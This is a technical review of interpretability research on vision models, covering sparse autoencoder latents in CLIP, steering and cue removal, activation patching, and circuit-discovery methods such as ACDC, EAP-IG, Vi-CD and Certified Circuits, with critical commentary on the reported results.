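A sparse autoencoder can have 65,536 latents, which is too many to inspect by hand. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP-Dissect, which compares a latent's activations over many images with the similarity CLIP computes between those images and each word in a list. The latent gets the word whose pattern matches best, and the strength of the match serves as an interpretability score.

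They labelled a dictionary for layer 22 of CLIP ViT-L/14 and counted how many words in each list had at least one latent.

| List | Words | Words with a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (visual attributes and objects) | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM (ImageNet concepts) | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER (ImageNet concepts) | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

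Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that a dictionary may lack the concept a user wants, even when it has far more latents than the list has words. That seems right, but the percentages are a rough guide. Every latent gets a word, even one without a clear meaning. Assigning the words at random would cover nearly all of Broden and about 96% of the 20,000 words, so high coverage doesn't show that the latents are good. Low coverage is also ambiguous, because near-synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" compete for the same latents and many common English words don't describe anything visible.

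Fry tried to label latents more directly by mapping a latent's direction into the space CLIP shares with text and finding the nearest ImageNet caption. The captions explained nothing about the latents, whether Fry used encoder or decoder directions. Fry spent less than a day on this, so the result is weak evidence that the approach can't work, but it is a reason not to assume that every direction inside CLIP can be treated as an image embedding.

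### The monosemanticity score

Pach and colleagues proposed a score that needs no words. Like Clarity, it measures how much the images that activate a latent resemble one another, but it gives more weight to strong activations. They rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest over all images is 0 and the highest is 1. With a_n as the rescaled activation on image n, and s_nm as the cosine similarity between images n and m according to a separate encoder, usually DINOv2, the score is

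MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. A pair counts heavily only if both images activate the latent.

Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a photograph of a ruler. A latent that activates at 1 on each parrot and 0.1 on the ruler scores (0.8 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 1.2 = 0.68. If it also activates at 1 on the ruler, the score drops to (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33.

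The formula in the paper's 2025 preprint divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. With that formula, a latent active on one image in a thousand would score almost zero, however consistent its images were. Both versions of the paper report the same scores for the same dictionaries, so the preprint's formula is probably a misprint, but code written from it would give very different results.

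To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed online workers the top images of two units and asked which set was more focused. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 100% when the scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56.6%, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1, so small differences in score between two latents mean little. Larger collections of human judgements, such as one with ratings of 6,600 features, can test a dictionary without relying on DINOv2's measure of similarity.

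In layer 22 of CLIP ViT-L/14, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent scored 0.66 in a dictionary of the same width and 1.00 in one 64 times as wide. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between neurons and latents. A neuron's activations are spread around a middle value, so after rescaling most images are near 0.5 and all pairs of images get similar weights. The score then approaches the average similarity of random images, however alike the images that activate the neuron most strongly are. Keeping only each neuron's largest activations would give a fairer comparison. By contrast, a latent that is active on just two near-identical photographs scores almost 1, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain one.

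Independent evidence supports the finding that latents are clearer than neurons. Fry looked at the top images for every MLP neuron in the layer and found that each neuron's images typically mixed three or four unrelated subjects. This makes the finding credible, though not the reported size of the difference.

The score also favors images that look alike over images that share a meaning. Fry's France latent would probably score poorly, because DINOv2 is unlikely to place a football shirt near a fighter jet, while a latent for one breed of dog would score well. A score from one model also can't safely be applied to another.

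Raising the monosemanticity score usually makes reconstruction worse. Pach and colleagues' dictionaries were the most monosemantic with one active latent per image, but they explained only 31.3% of the variance, compared with 66.8% for 20 active latents and 74.9% for 50. They chose 20 as a compromise. They also preferred Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct the activation separately from the first 6% of the latents, the first 19%, the first 44% and all of them. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. The Matryoshka design raised the best scores in most comparisons and lowered explained variance by two or three percentage points.

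### Steering CLIP

A latent with a clear meaning may still have no effect on the model. Joseph and colleagues tested for an effect by setting one latent to a fixed value on every patch and measuring how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score sums the squared changes over the vocabulary and averages the result over images. If steering moves all the probability onto n words equally, the score is about 1/n, so moving it all onto one word gives a score near 1.

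A latent counted as steerable if its score exceeded 0.10, equivalent to fewer than about ten equally likely words. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents (11%) passed, and about 100 put nearly all the probability on one word. The share was typically 10% to 15% in CLIP's deeper layers. One latent produced "dragon" alone, while another spread its effect over "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". The score doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as high as one that promotes two words for trees. It also understates the steerability of latents that match no word in the vocabulary.

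The steering value was set to 150 because larger values had no further effect. A test at such an extreme value shows what a latent can push the output toward, but little about its effect in ordinary images.

Joseph and colleagues also compared latents with neurons. Steering a quarter of the latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons. But there were around 12,300 latents in that quarter and only 192 neurons, out of 768 residual-stream dimensions, so the neurons reached more words per unit. The dictionary's advantage is that it offers more directions, which is still useful to someone looking for a particular concept.

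#### Removing unwanted cues

In practice, researchers more often want to remove a cue. Joseph and colleagues used CelebA, where hair colour can mislead a classifier that sorts faces by gender. They set to zero the latents that were more active on blond faces by at least a threshold τ, which they chose using validation images. Accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 77.78% to 81.11% at layers 7 and 8, and to 86.67% at layer 9 when they accepted a loss of up to 4% in other groups. The group's accuracy never exceeded 78.89% when they removed random latents, or 80.56% when they removed selected neurons.

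The accuracies differ by multiples of 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180 images. The first gain is therefore six more correct images, using the best of 12 layers and several dictionaries. The second is 16 more, which is better evidence. Both gains would be more convincing if the researchers had also used validation images to choose the layer.

On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.43% to 24.61%, or to 36.6% when a loss elsewhere was acceptable. Both gains are well below the 25 points that Gandelsman and colleagues gained by averaging out location heads, although they used a larger CLIP model with a higher starting accuracy. Dictionaries trained on CelebA or Waterbirds had no clear advantage over those trained on ImageNet.

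Removing latents worked better against typographic attacks. Joseph and colleagues compared removing 495 text-related latents in the last layer with Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token to the class names.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Latents removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
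| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the latents lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Used alone, this method beat Defense-Prefix on only one benchmark, by one point. Combining the two methods worked best on the third benchmark because Defense-Prefix changes the text side of CLIP, while removing latents changes the image side.

#### Steering without labels

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes VS2, a method for steering CLIP without choosing latents by hand. VS2 amplifies the latents already active on an image and adds the result to the activation. It needs no labels and doesn't change CLIP's weights. If the dictionary reconstructs an unfamiliar kind of image badly, VS2 may amplify the wrong latents and reduce accuracy. It therefore checks the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) first and uses ordinary CLIP when that fraction is too high.

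### Steering models that use CLIP's output

Many larger systems take CLIP's activations as input, so an edit inside CLIP can change the text or images they generate. Pach and colleagues inserted a Matryoshka autoencoder after the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, so that its language model received edited image tokens. They gave the model a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a "pencil" latent, the poem first gained attributes of pencils and then became a poem about pencils.

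A larger test compared 100 latents with difference in means, a method that steers along the difference between average activations with and without a concept. The language model GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

| Result | Latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA still follows the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
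| Description of unrelated images stays correct | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The latents were clearly better for suppression, because both methods removed the concept equally often and the latents did much less damage elsewhere. The insertion results are harder to interpret, because weaker steering would also insert the concept less often and leave more of the answer intact. Comparing the methods at several strengths would be fairer.

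In another check, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA for one word about a white image and compared the answer with the latent's top images in CLIP's embedding space. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259, which is about half the gap between random class names (0.185) and correct ones (0.283). Some latents had no clear effect, and others were less specific than their top images implied. For example, a golden retriever latent could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. The language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as CLIP does, in which case the sparse autoencoder is not at fault.

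Image generators that take CLIP embeddings can also show the effect of an edit. Kulkarni and colleagues switched off every latent except one and passed the reconstruction to UnCLIP, a generator of this kind. The pictures are easier to inspect than probabilities over 5,000 words, but, as with the Diffusion Steering Lens, the generator may add details that are not in the reconstruction.

### Latents that are clear but don't steer

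Kulkarni and colleagues scored the same 65,536 latents for both interpretability and steerability. They used the CLIP-Dissect score to measure interpretability. To measure steerability, they set each latent to a fixed value in LLaVA, asked the model for one word about a white image, and compared that word with the latent's label. They then split the latents into those above and below average on each score.

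| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 23,763 (36.3%) | 16,403 (25.0%) |
| High interpretability | 13,022 (19.9%) | 12,348 (18.8%) |

Only 18.8% of the latents were above average on both interpretability and steerability, though that figure depends on the researchers' cutoffs. The table also shows that the two properties are only weakly related, since 49% of the interpretable latents were steerable, compared with 41% of the others. A clear label is therefore a poor way to choose a latent for steering.

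The two scores are not fully independent, because steerability depends on the label. A latent that always makes LLaVA answer "harbour" gets a low score if CLIP-Dissect has labelled it "crane", so some latents that seem unsteerable may just be mislabelled. Pach and colleagues compared LLaVA's answer with the latent's top images instead, which avoids this problem but brings back the bias of top images.

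Their remedy is the concept-bottleneck SAE. They delete the latents with the lowest combined scores, freeze the rest, and train a small additional autoencoder with one unit for each concept on a user's list. It is trained to restore the lost reconstruction, match its units to their named concepts, and make a steered unit recoverable from the edited activation. They report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. Part of the gain must come from the deletion, since removing the lowest scores raises the average. For a user who needs a particular concept, the added units are more useful than the deletion, because an ordinary dictionary may have no latent for that concept.

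### Using a language model's dictionary for images

Language models already have large dictionaries with labelled latents. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reused them for image tokens. Their method, VISTA, keeps the image encoder and the language model frozen and trains only the linear projector between them. The usual loss rewards correct answers about the image. VISTA adds

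L_SAE = average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

where e is an image token inside the language model and SAE is an autoencoder trained on text. The added loss pushes the projector towards image tokens that the text dictionary can reconstruct. A patch that shows a dog should then activate a latent already labelled "dog".

The share of strongly active latents whose labels matched something in the image more than tripled. The smallest language model, Gemma-2-2B, generally got slightly worse on standard benchmarks, while LLaMA-3.1-8B improved on most of them. These results show that a projector can learn to use text features, but they are not evidence that an ordinary vision-language model uses them, because the training changed the tokens under study. Without the added loss, image tokens in Gemma came to fit the text dictionary in later layers, but those in LLaMA-3.1-8B did not.

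Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the most active token for an object lay on that object. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, it was on the object in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (the image counterpart of V-JEPA) and 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models but stayed well behind DINOv2. This fits the earlier finding that class readings from patches indicate location only roughly. It also affects steering, because if the "cat" latent is active on a patch of carpet, editing the cat's patches may not remove the cat.

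When tokens keep their location, a user can subtract a concept's direction from a few patches, or add another, and leave the rest of the scene alone. Kravets and colleagues report improvements of 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them over the best methods that work on the image encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) made patch-level edits without a language model. They changed latents and read the result from a segmentation head, which labels every patch and so shows directly whether an edit has spread beyond the intended patches.

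### What fine-tuning does to a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary describes the model it was trained on. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a Top-K autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, fine-tuned CLIP to classify images, and then applied the original dictionary to the fine-tuned model's embeddings (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*).

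| Model | FVU | Original latents still active |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19% |
| WiSE-FT (averages the old and new weights) | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the embedding | 0.23 | 67% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the dictionary reconstructed embeddings worse every time than a baseline that predicted the average embedding. Its latents would still produce activation values and top images, so a user who skipped the reconstruction test might not notice that the labels no longer applied.

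In the last row, the embeddings hardly changed, yet a third of the active latents did. Morelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has begun to use different features. Some of the turnover may instead come from Top-K, which can switch one latent for another when their values are nearly tied. Adding random noise as small as this change to the original embeddings would show how much turnover to expect without learning.

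Their own method, SAE-FT, uses the dictionary during fine-tuning. Let Δr be the change in an image's embedding and Δs the change in its code. One part of the added loss, ‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖², penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. The other part penalises activating latents that were inactive on the same image in the original model. CLIP can then adjust the strength of features it already uses, for example by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint" to tell a fire engine from a pickup truck, but adding new features increases the loss.

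The researchers report that SAE-FT matches or exceeds the best existing methods on ImageNet and on variants with unusual kinds of images. They acknowledge that the plain penalty on embedding changes achieves most of the robustness. The dictionary's main benefit is therefore a record of which features changed, which is only as reliable as the labels. The autoencoder isn't needed once training ends, so the fine-tuned model runs at its usual speed.

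## Finding the connections that carry a behaviour

Steering shows that a latent affects the output, but not which components produce the latent or respond to it. To trace a behaviour through a model, researchers copy activations between two runs, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They can copy a whole component's output or only what it sends to one other component. They then discard the connections that make little difference to the behaviour, and the remaining connections form a circuit.

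### Patching one attention head

Activation patching uses a clean image, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted image, which doesn't. In Joseph's cat and dog demonstration, the dog photograph is the clean image. Copying the CLS output of layer 11, head 4 from the dog's run into the cat's run changes the cat's label to "Border collie".

A change of label is a coarse result, so many studies report how much of the gap between the two runs the copy closes:

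recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a difference between two class scores, here Border collie minus tabby cat. Suppose the difference is 6 for the dog photograph, −4 for the cat photograph and 1 after patching. The recovery is then (1 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 50%. Patching changed the label even though it closed only half of the gap.

According to Joseph, the head's CLS output collects information from patches that show the animal's ears and face. Only one MLP and the output head come after this attention head, so the demonstration identifies a late step in the computation but does not show which earlier components recognised the ears. The two photographs also differ in more than the animal, so the copied numbers may include information about pose or background.

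The direction of copying affects the result. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose two heads both detect dogs and either is enough. Restoring either head brings back the dog score, so both seem important, but corrupting only one makes it seem unimportant because the other still works. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that results can change with the choice of measure and corrupted input.

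The tokens to patch depend on the layer. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) patched three vision-language models using pairs of images that differ in a marked region. Copying the tokens in that region had a large effect in early layers. In later layers it had almost none, and copying the final token began to work. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared images such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and found that patching only the last token, the usual practice in language models, failed. Copying all the image tokens reproduced 97% to 101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, but only 70% in Qwen2-VL.

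### Removing an object from an image

A researcher can change one word in a sentence and leave the rest alone. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet", which changes the expected verb from "are" to "is". Both sentences are natural. In a photograph, by contrast, a zebra may cover twenty patches, and the researcher has to remove it and put something in its place.

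Painting the object black is the simplest method, but Jain, Salman and colleagues warn in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that this can introduce its own bias. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about filling the region with an average colour, because a classifier can respond to the shape of the mask. For example, a grey region with the outline of a giraffe still suggests a giraffe. Jain and colleagues show that transformers allow a more natural kind of removal. A ViT can run without the object's patches, which avoids the problem. But leaving out patches doesn't help with activation patching, because a missing token has no activation to copy.

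Blurring keeps more of the photograph, but a blurred orange is still round and orange. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes blurring as a good candidate, along with inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible background. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, say that blurring, adding noise and greying out often produce unrealistic images. They added an inpainter to three methods for explaining classifiers, and all three became more accurate and less sensitive to their settings. Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, also used inpainting to test explanations of ViTs, and got more consistent scores across models with different training.

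Noise is easy to add and doesn't require an outline of the object. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds Gaussian noise of three standard deviations to every image token, enough to reduce accuracy to chance. The noise destroys the background as well as the object, so a component can seem important for recognising a zebra when it carries general information about the scene.

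In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) compared patching with noise to patching with pairs of real photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. In the vision-language models BLIP and LLaVA, noise picked out only the last MLP layers, while the photograph pairs also picked out earlier ones. They attributed this to a flaw in the noise method, partly because studies of language models had found the middle layers important, but those studies aren't independent evidence about BLIP and LLaVA. A better reason to trust the pairs is that images inpainted with Stable Diffusion gave very similar results to the photographs.

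Each kind of natural pair has its own limits. The photographs of the puppy and the goat have different backgrounds. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by flipping an image horizontally and swapping the answer from "left" to "right". This leaves no editing marks but only works for questions about left and right. The paper keeps only the pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly, so that both runs contain a usable signal.

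Inpainting is the best general choice for a class such as "zebra", because it removes the object and leaves most of the photograph natural. However, Golovanevsky and colleagues saw artefacts such as extra fingers, and an inpainter may leave the zebra's shadow or fill the gap with a horse. Checking that the model no longer predicts "zebra" on the edited image catches some of these failures, but an image with a horse in the gap would still pass.

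### From components to connections

Patching a head's output changes what every later component receives from it. But because the residual stream is a sum, the input to an MLP in layer 7, for example, contains a separate term from each earlier head and MLP, and software can replace one of these terms for that MLP alone. Each term is called an edge from the sender to the receiver.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for important edges with ACDC, the program that Prisma can connect to. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge with its value from the corrupted run and measures the KL divergence, which is how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than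 a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge corrupted while it tests the remaining edges.

On a task where GPT-2 Small completes a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But the results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted data. For two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with corrupted examples but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, even though zeros are a less natural replacement.

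ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from u to v as

score = (z′ − z) · g

where z and z′ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input in the clean run. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass provide every score. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between z and z′. On a small language model, the scores matched the true patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27), although EAP still found most of the known circuits better than ACDC did. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and ACDC on the edges that remain.

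EAP can miss an important edge if the gradient is flat. Suppose the output is the smaller of z and 1, and the activation falls from z = 3 to z′ = 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, but its gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), introduced by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs:

score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ g(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

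With m = 5 steps, and z moving in proportion to the blend, the gradient is 1 at z = 0.6 and 0 at the other four points. The estimated change is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is much closer to the true value of 1. For a ViT, blending the two inputs is equivalent to overlaying the images, such as a half-transparent zebra over grass, because the model's first step is linear in the pixels. Some of the gradients therefore come from images unlike ordinary photographs.

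Hanna and colleagues judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They corrupt every edge outside it and measure how much of the original behaviour remains, on the same scale as the recovery formula above. Older work counted how many components a circuit shared with one found by hand, but they concluded that high overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

### Vi-CD

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to image models. Their method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), selects edges between attention heads and MLPs, whereas earlier circuits in vision mostly consisted of neurons or channels. They applied it to a supervised ViT-B and to the CLIP ViT-B/32 for which Prisma provides dictionaries.

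#### Counting the edges

In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each layer has 13 components: the 12 heads and an MLP. A head in layer l, counting from zero, has 1 + 13l incoming edges, one from the embedded image and one from each component in the earlier layers. One head per layer gives 870 edges across the 12 layers, so all the heads together have 10,440. An MLP has the same incoming edges as a head in its layer, plus one from each of that layer's 12 heads. The model's output has an edge from the embedded image and from every component.

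| Receiver | Separate heads | Shared input for each layer's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10,440 | 870 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 2,041 |

GPT-2 Small has the same layout, but researchers usually count the inputs to a head's queries, keys and values as separate receivers. That gives 3 × 10,440 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491, the figure that Hanna and colleagues report.

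Vi-CD uses the smaller graph in the last column, where all the heads in a layer share one input node but still send their outputs separately. This makes the graph 5.7 times smaller without changing what the model computes, but it also makes the circuit less detailed. For example, if there is an edge from an MLP in layer 3 to the attention in layer 7, the circuit doesn't show which of the 12 heads in layer 7 uses it.

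#### The pruning procedure

For a given circuit, component v receives

input to v = Σ [i · r(clean) + (1 − i) · r(corrupted)]

The sum runs over all the senders, r is a sender's contribution to the residual stream, and i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. For edges in the circuit, r(clean) has to be the value the sender computes during the patched run, as Hanna and colleagues specify for their version. If the software used a value saved from a clean run, a few edges into the output could restore the prediction whatever happened to the edges before them.

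The images come from ForAug, a dataset that outlines the objects in ImageNet photographs and inpaints the gaps. To find the circuit for one class, Vi-CD takes 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inpainted copies and save every component's contribution.
2. Run the original photographs with all the edges in place.
3. Replace one edge with its saved value and measure the change in the target class's score.
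4. Leave the edge out for good if the change is below a threshold, and otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other edges.

Żukowska and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, aiming to keep at least 80% of the performance with as few edges as possible. They use the target score because a classifier's decision depends on it more directly than on the whole distribution over classes. However, this method keeps edges that raise every class's score equally, even though they don't affect the decision.

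They then measure the circuit's accuracy. Testing with a different measure from the one that guided the pruning is good practice, since the circuit might otherwise score well only because of a quirk in the measure.

### Ten times fewer edges

On the supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD kept nearly all of the accuracy with under 10% of the edges, or about 200. The best alternative, EAP-IG, needed roughly ten times as many for similar accuracy. EAP did barely better than removing edges at random, and changing the number of steps in EAP-IG made little difference. The pattern was the same for CLIP. Żukowska and colleagues built both alternatives on Prisma and gave them the same reduced graph, so Vi-CD's advantage doesn't come from starting with a smaller graph.

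Vi-CD's advantage over EAP and EAP-IG may come partly from testing edges after others have been removed, not only from avoiding errors in the gradient estimates. EAP and EAP-IG score each edge with all the others intact, so if two edges carry the same information, both may score low and be removed. Vi-CD removes one and then tests the other, which shows that the second is now needed. Patching each edge exactly, but with all the others intact, would separate this advantage from the benefit of exact measurement.

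The sign of an edge's effect could also matter. Vi-CD can drop edges that lower the target score, since removing them doesn't reduce that score. Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute effect, and they point out that ranking by signed effect would give better-performing circuits but lose components that work against the answer. If the image versions of EAP and EAP-IG also used absolute scores, some of the edges they kept would have carried evidence against the class.

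The accuracy test uses only images of the target class, so a zebra circuit can lose the connections that distinguish zebras from horses and still label every zebra correctly. Testing the circuit on photographs of horses would show whether it mislabels them as zebras.

#### Similar classes, similar circuits

Żukowska and colleagues compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. In CLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped more with each other than with the circuits for revolvers or tench, a fish. The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles. Vi-CD never compares classes during the search, so the greater overlap between classes with similar meanings is good evidence that the circuits reflect something about the model.

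They also searched for circuits that separate two classes, using images of both. Most of the edges in these circuits also appeared in both classes' individual circuits. This supports their view that the model reuses the same pathways. It also suggests that much of a "church" circuit may recognise objects in general, with only a small part specific to churches.

### Steering with a typographic circuit

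To find the circuit behind typographic attacks on CLIP, Żukowska and colleagues used a photograph with added text as the clean input and the same photograph without text as the corrupted one. The circuit therefore has to preserve the model's mistake. They tried 29 words, such as "orange" and "espresso", and used 13 that often fooled the model.

For each component in the circuit, they computed a direction v by averaging the difference between its normalised activations with and without the text, separately at each token position. During use, they change the component's output h to

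h′ = h − α · max(c, 0) · v, with c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

At α = 1, this removes the component of h along v. If that component is negative, the maximum leaves h unchanged.

| Text used in the attack | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
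| Words along the border (bezel) | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers reported results at the steering strength that had cut attack success by 90%, so the low success rates partly reflect that choice. The drop in ordinary accuracy is more informative, at just over one point for large and small text and about seven points for bezel attacks.

The bezel comparison is open to some doubt because its starting figures don match those from the initial trials. In those trials, "orange" fooled CLIP 83.2% of the time as a bezel, 84.3% as small text and 56.5% as large text. In the steering results, it starts at 57% to 59% under all three headings, and other words show the same pattern. The final tests may therefore have used large text throughout, with only the circuits coming from the three kinds of attack. If so, the last row shows how well a bezel circuit works against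 large text, and the defence against bezel attacks remains untested.

Steering the same number of random edges reduced accuracy about as much but stopped far fewer attacks, and strong steering of edges outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, made attacks more successful. Both results support the identified circuits. Steering only the early part of the circuit was enough to stop most attacks, which suggests that information about the text enters these pathways well before the last layers, where the Prisma team removed text-related latents. Because the steering directions come from known attack words, the results don't show how well the method would stop attacks that use a new word.

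A second experiment used the circuits for revolvers, rifles and assault rifles to make image search safer. The benchmark, RoCOCO, inserts words for dangerous objects into captions and counts how often CLIP matches a harmless image to one of these captions. Steering with the circuits reduced this rate from 11.68% to about 5%, and CLIP still found correct captions about as well as before. But steering with random edges reduced the rate to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement doesn't depend on having the right circuit.

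### What limits these circuits

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. At that similarity, two circuits of 200 edges share 150 to 178 edges. Two random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 0.05, so the method finds something repeatable. But a researcher can't treat every edge in one run as part of the mechanism. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

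The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, the search will remove one and keep the other, and a small difference in the images can determine which. They suggest thinking of a distribution of possible circuits instead of a single correct one. Too little data also contributes, since stability rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128. ImageNet has about ten times that many training images per class, so larger samples could show how much variation remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that circuits also vary with the definition of the graph, the rule for selecting edges and the measure of faithfulness.

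The inpainted pairs impose a more basic limit. The original and its copy have the same background, so an edge that carries only background information has nearly the same value in both runs. Replacing it changes almost nothing, so Vi-CD removes it. The faithfulness test has the same gap, because the corrupted edges still supply the background to the circuit. If a model recognises water birds partly by the water, the circuit for water birds won't show it. Żukowska and colleagues present the exclusion as an advantage, which it is for studying how the model recognises the object itself. Someone looking for shortcuts would need pairs that show the same bird on different backgrounds.

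The computation required limits the method to fairly small models. Testing 2,041 edges on 128 images means processing about 261,000 images for one circuit, a fifth as many as ImageNet contains. Treating each attention head separately would raise this to about 1.5 million. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and each run also gets slower as the model grows.

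An edge between an attention head and an MLP can carry many features at once, and the circuit doesn't separate them. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents address that problem.

### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tackle instability by keeping only the components that a search selects consistently. They draw 1,000 random subsets from 50 images of a class, deleting each image with probability 0.6, which leaves 20 on average, and run the search on each subset. A component enters the circuit if the procedure can confirm that its selection rate exceeds a threshold τ of 95%. The procedure rejects components with rates below 5% and abstains on those in between, and both groups are left out of the circuit.

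This comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, every firm decision would stay the same after up to r changes to the set of images, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

For τ = 0.95 and a deletion probability p of 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change among 50 images. Raising p to 0.99 extends it to 59 changes, but each search then uses only 1% of the images. On the convolutional network ResNet-101, this worked well with 1,000 images per class and poorly with 50.

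The main vision results also come from ResNet-101, where the components are channels. The certified circuits correctly classified 95% of the images in their class using 34% of the channels, while circuits from the ordinary search classified 83% correctly using 70%. On ViT-B/16, the two methods' best accuracies differed by at most about two points, although some of the certified circuits were smaller. The method has therefore shown little gain in accuracy on vision transformers, the architecture that most vision toolkits support.

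The ResNet accuracies should be interpreted carefully because the full model scores only 78%. A circuit can score higher than the full model if it has lost the channels that favour other classes, and here too each test uses only the images assigned to the circuit's own class. The results on ImageNet-O suggest that this loss affects the scores. The certified circuits score 98% on ImageNet-O, which Anani and colleagues describe as a set of images whose objects belong to none of ImageNet's classes. A high score there seems to mean that a circuit assigns its class to images of something else.

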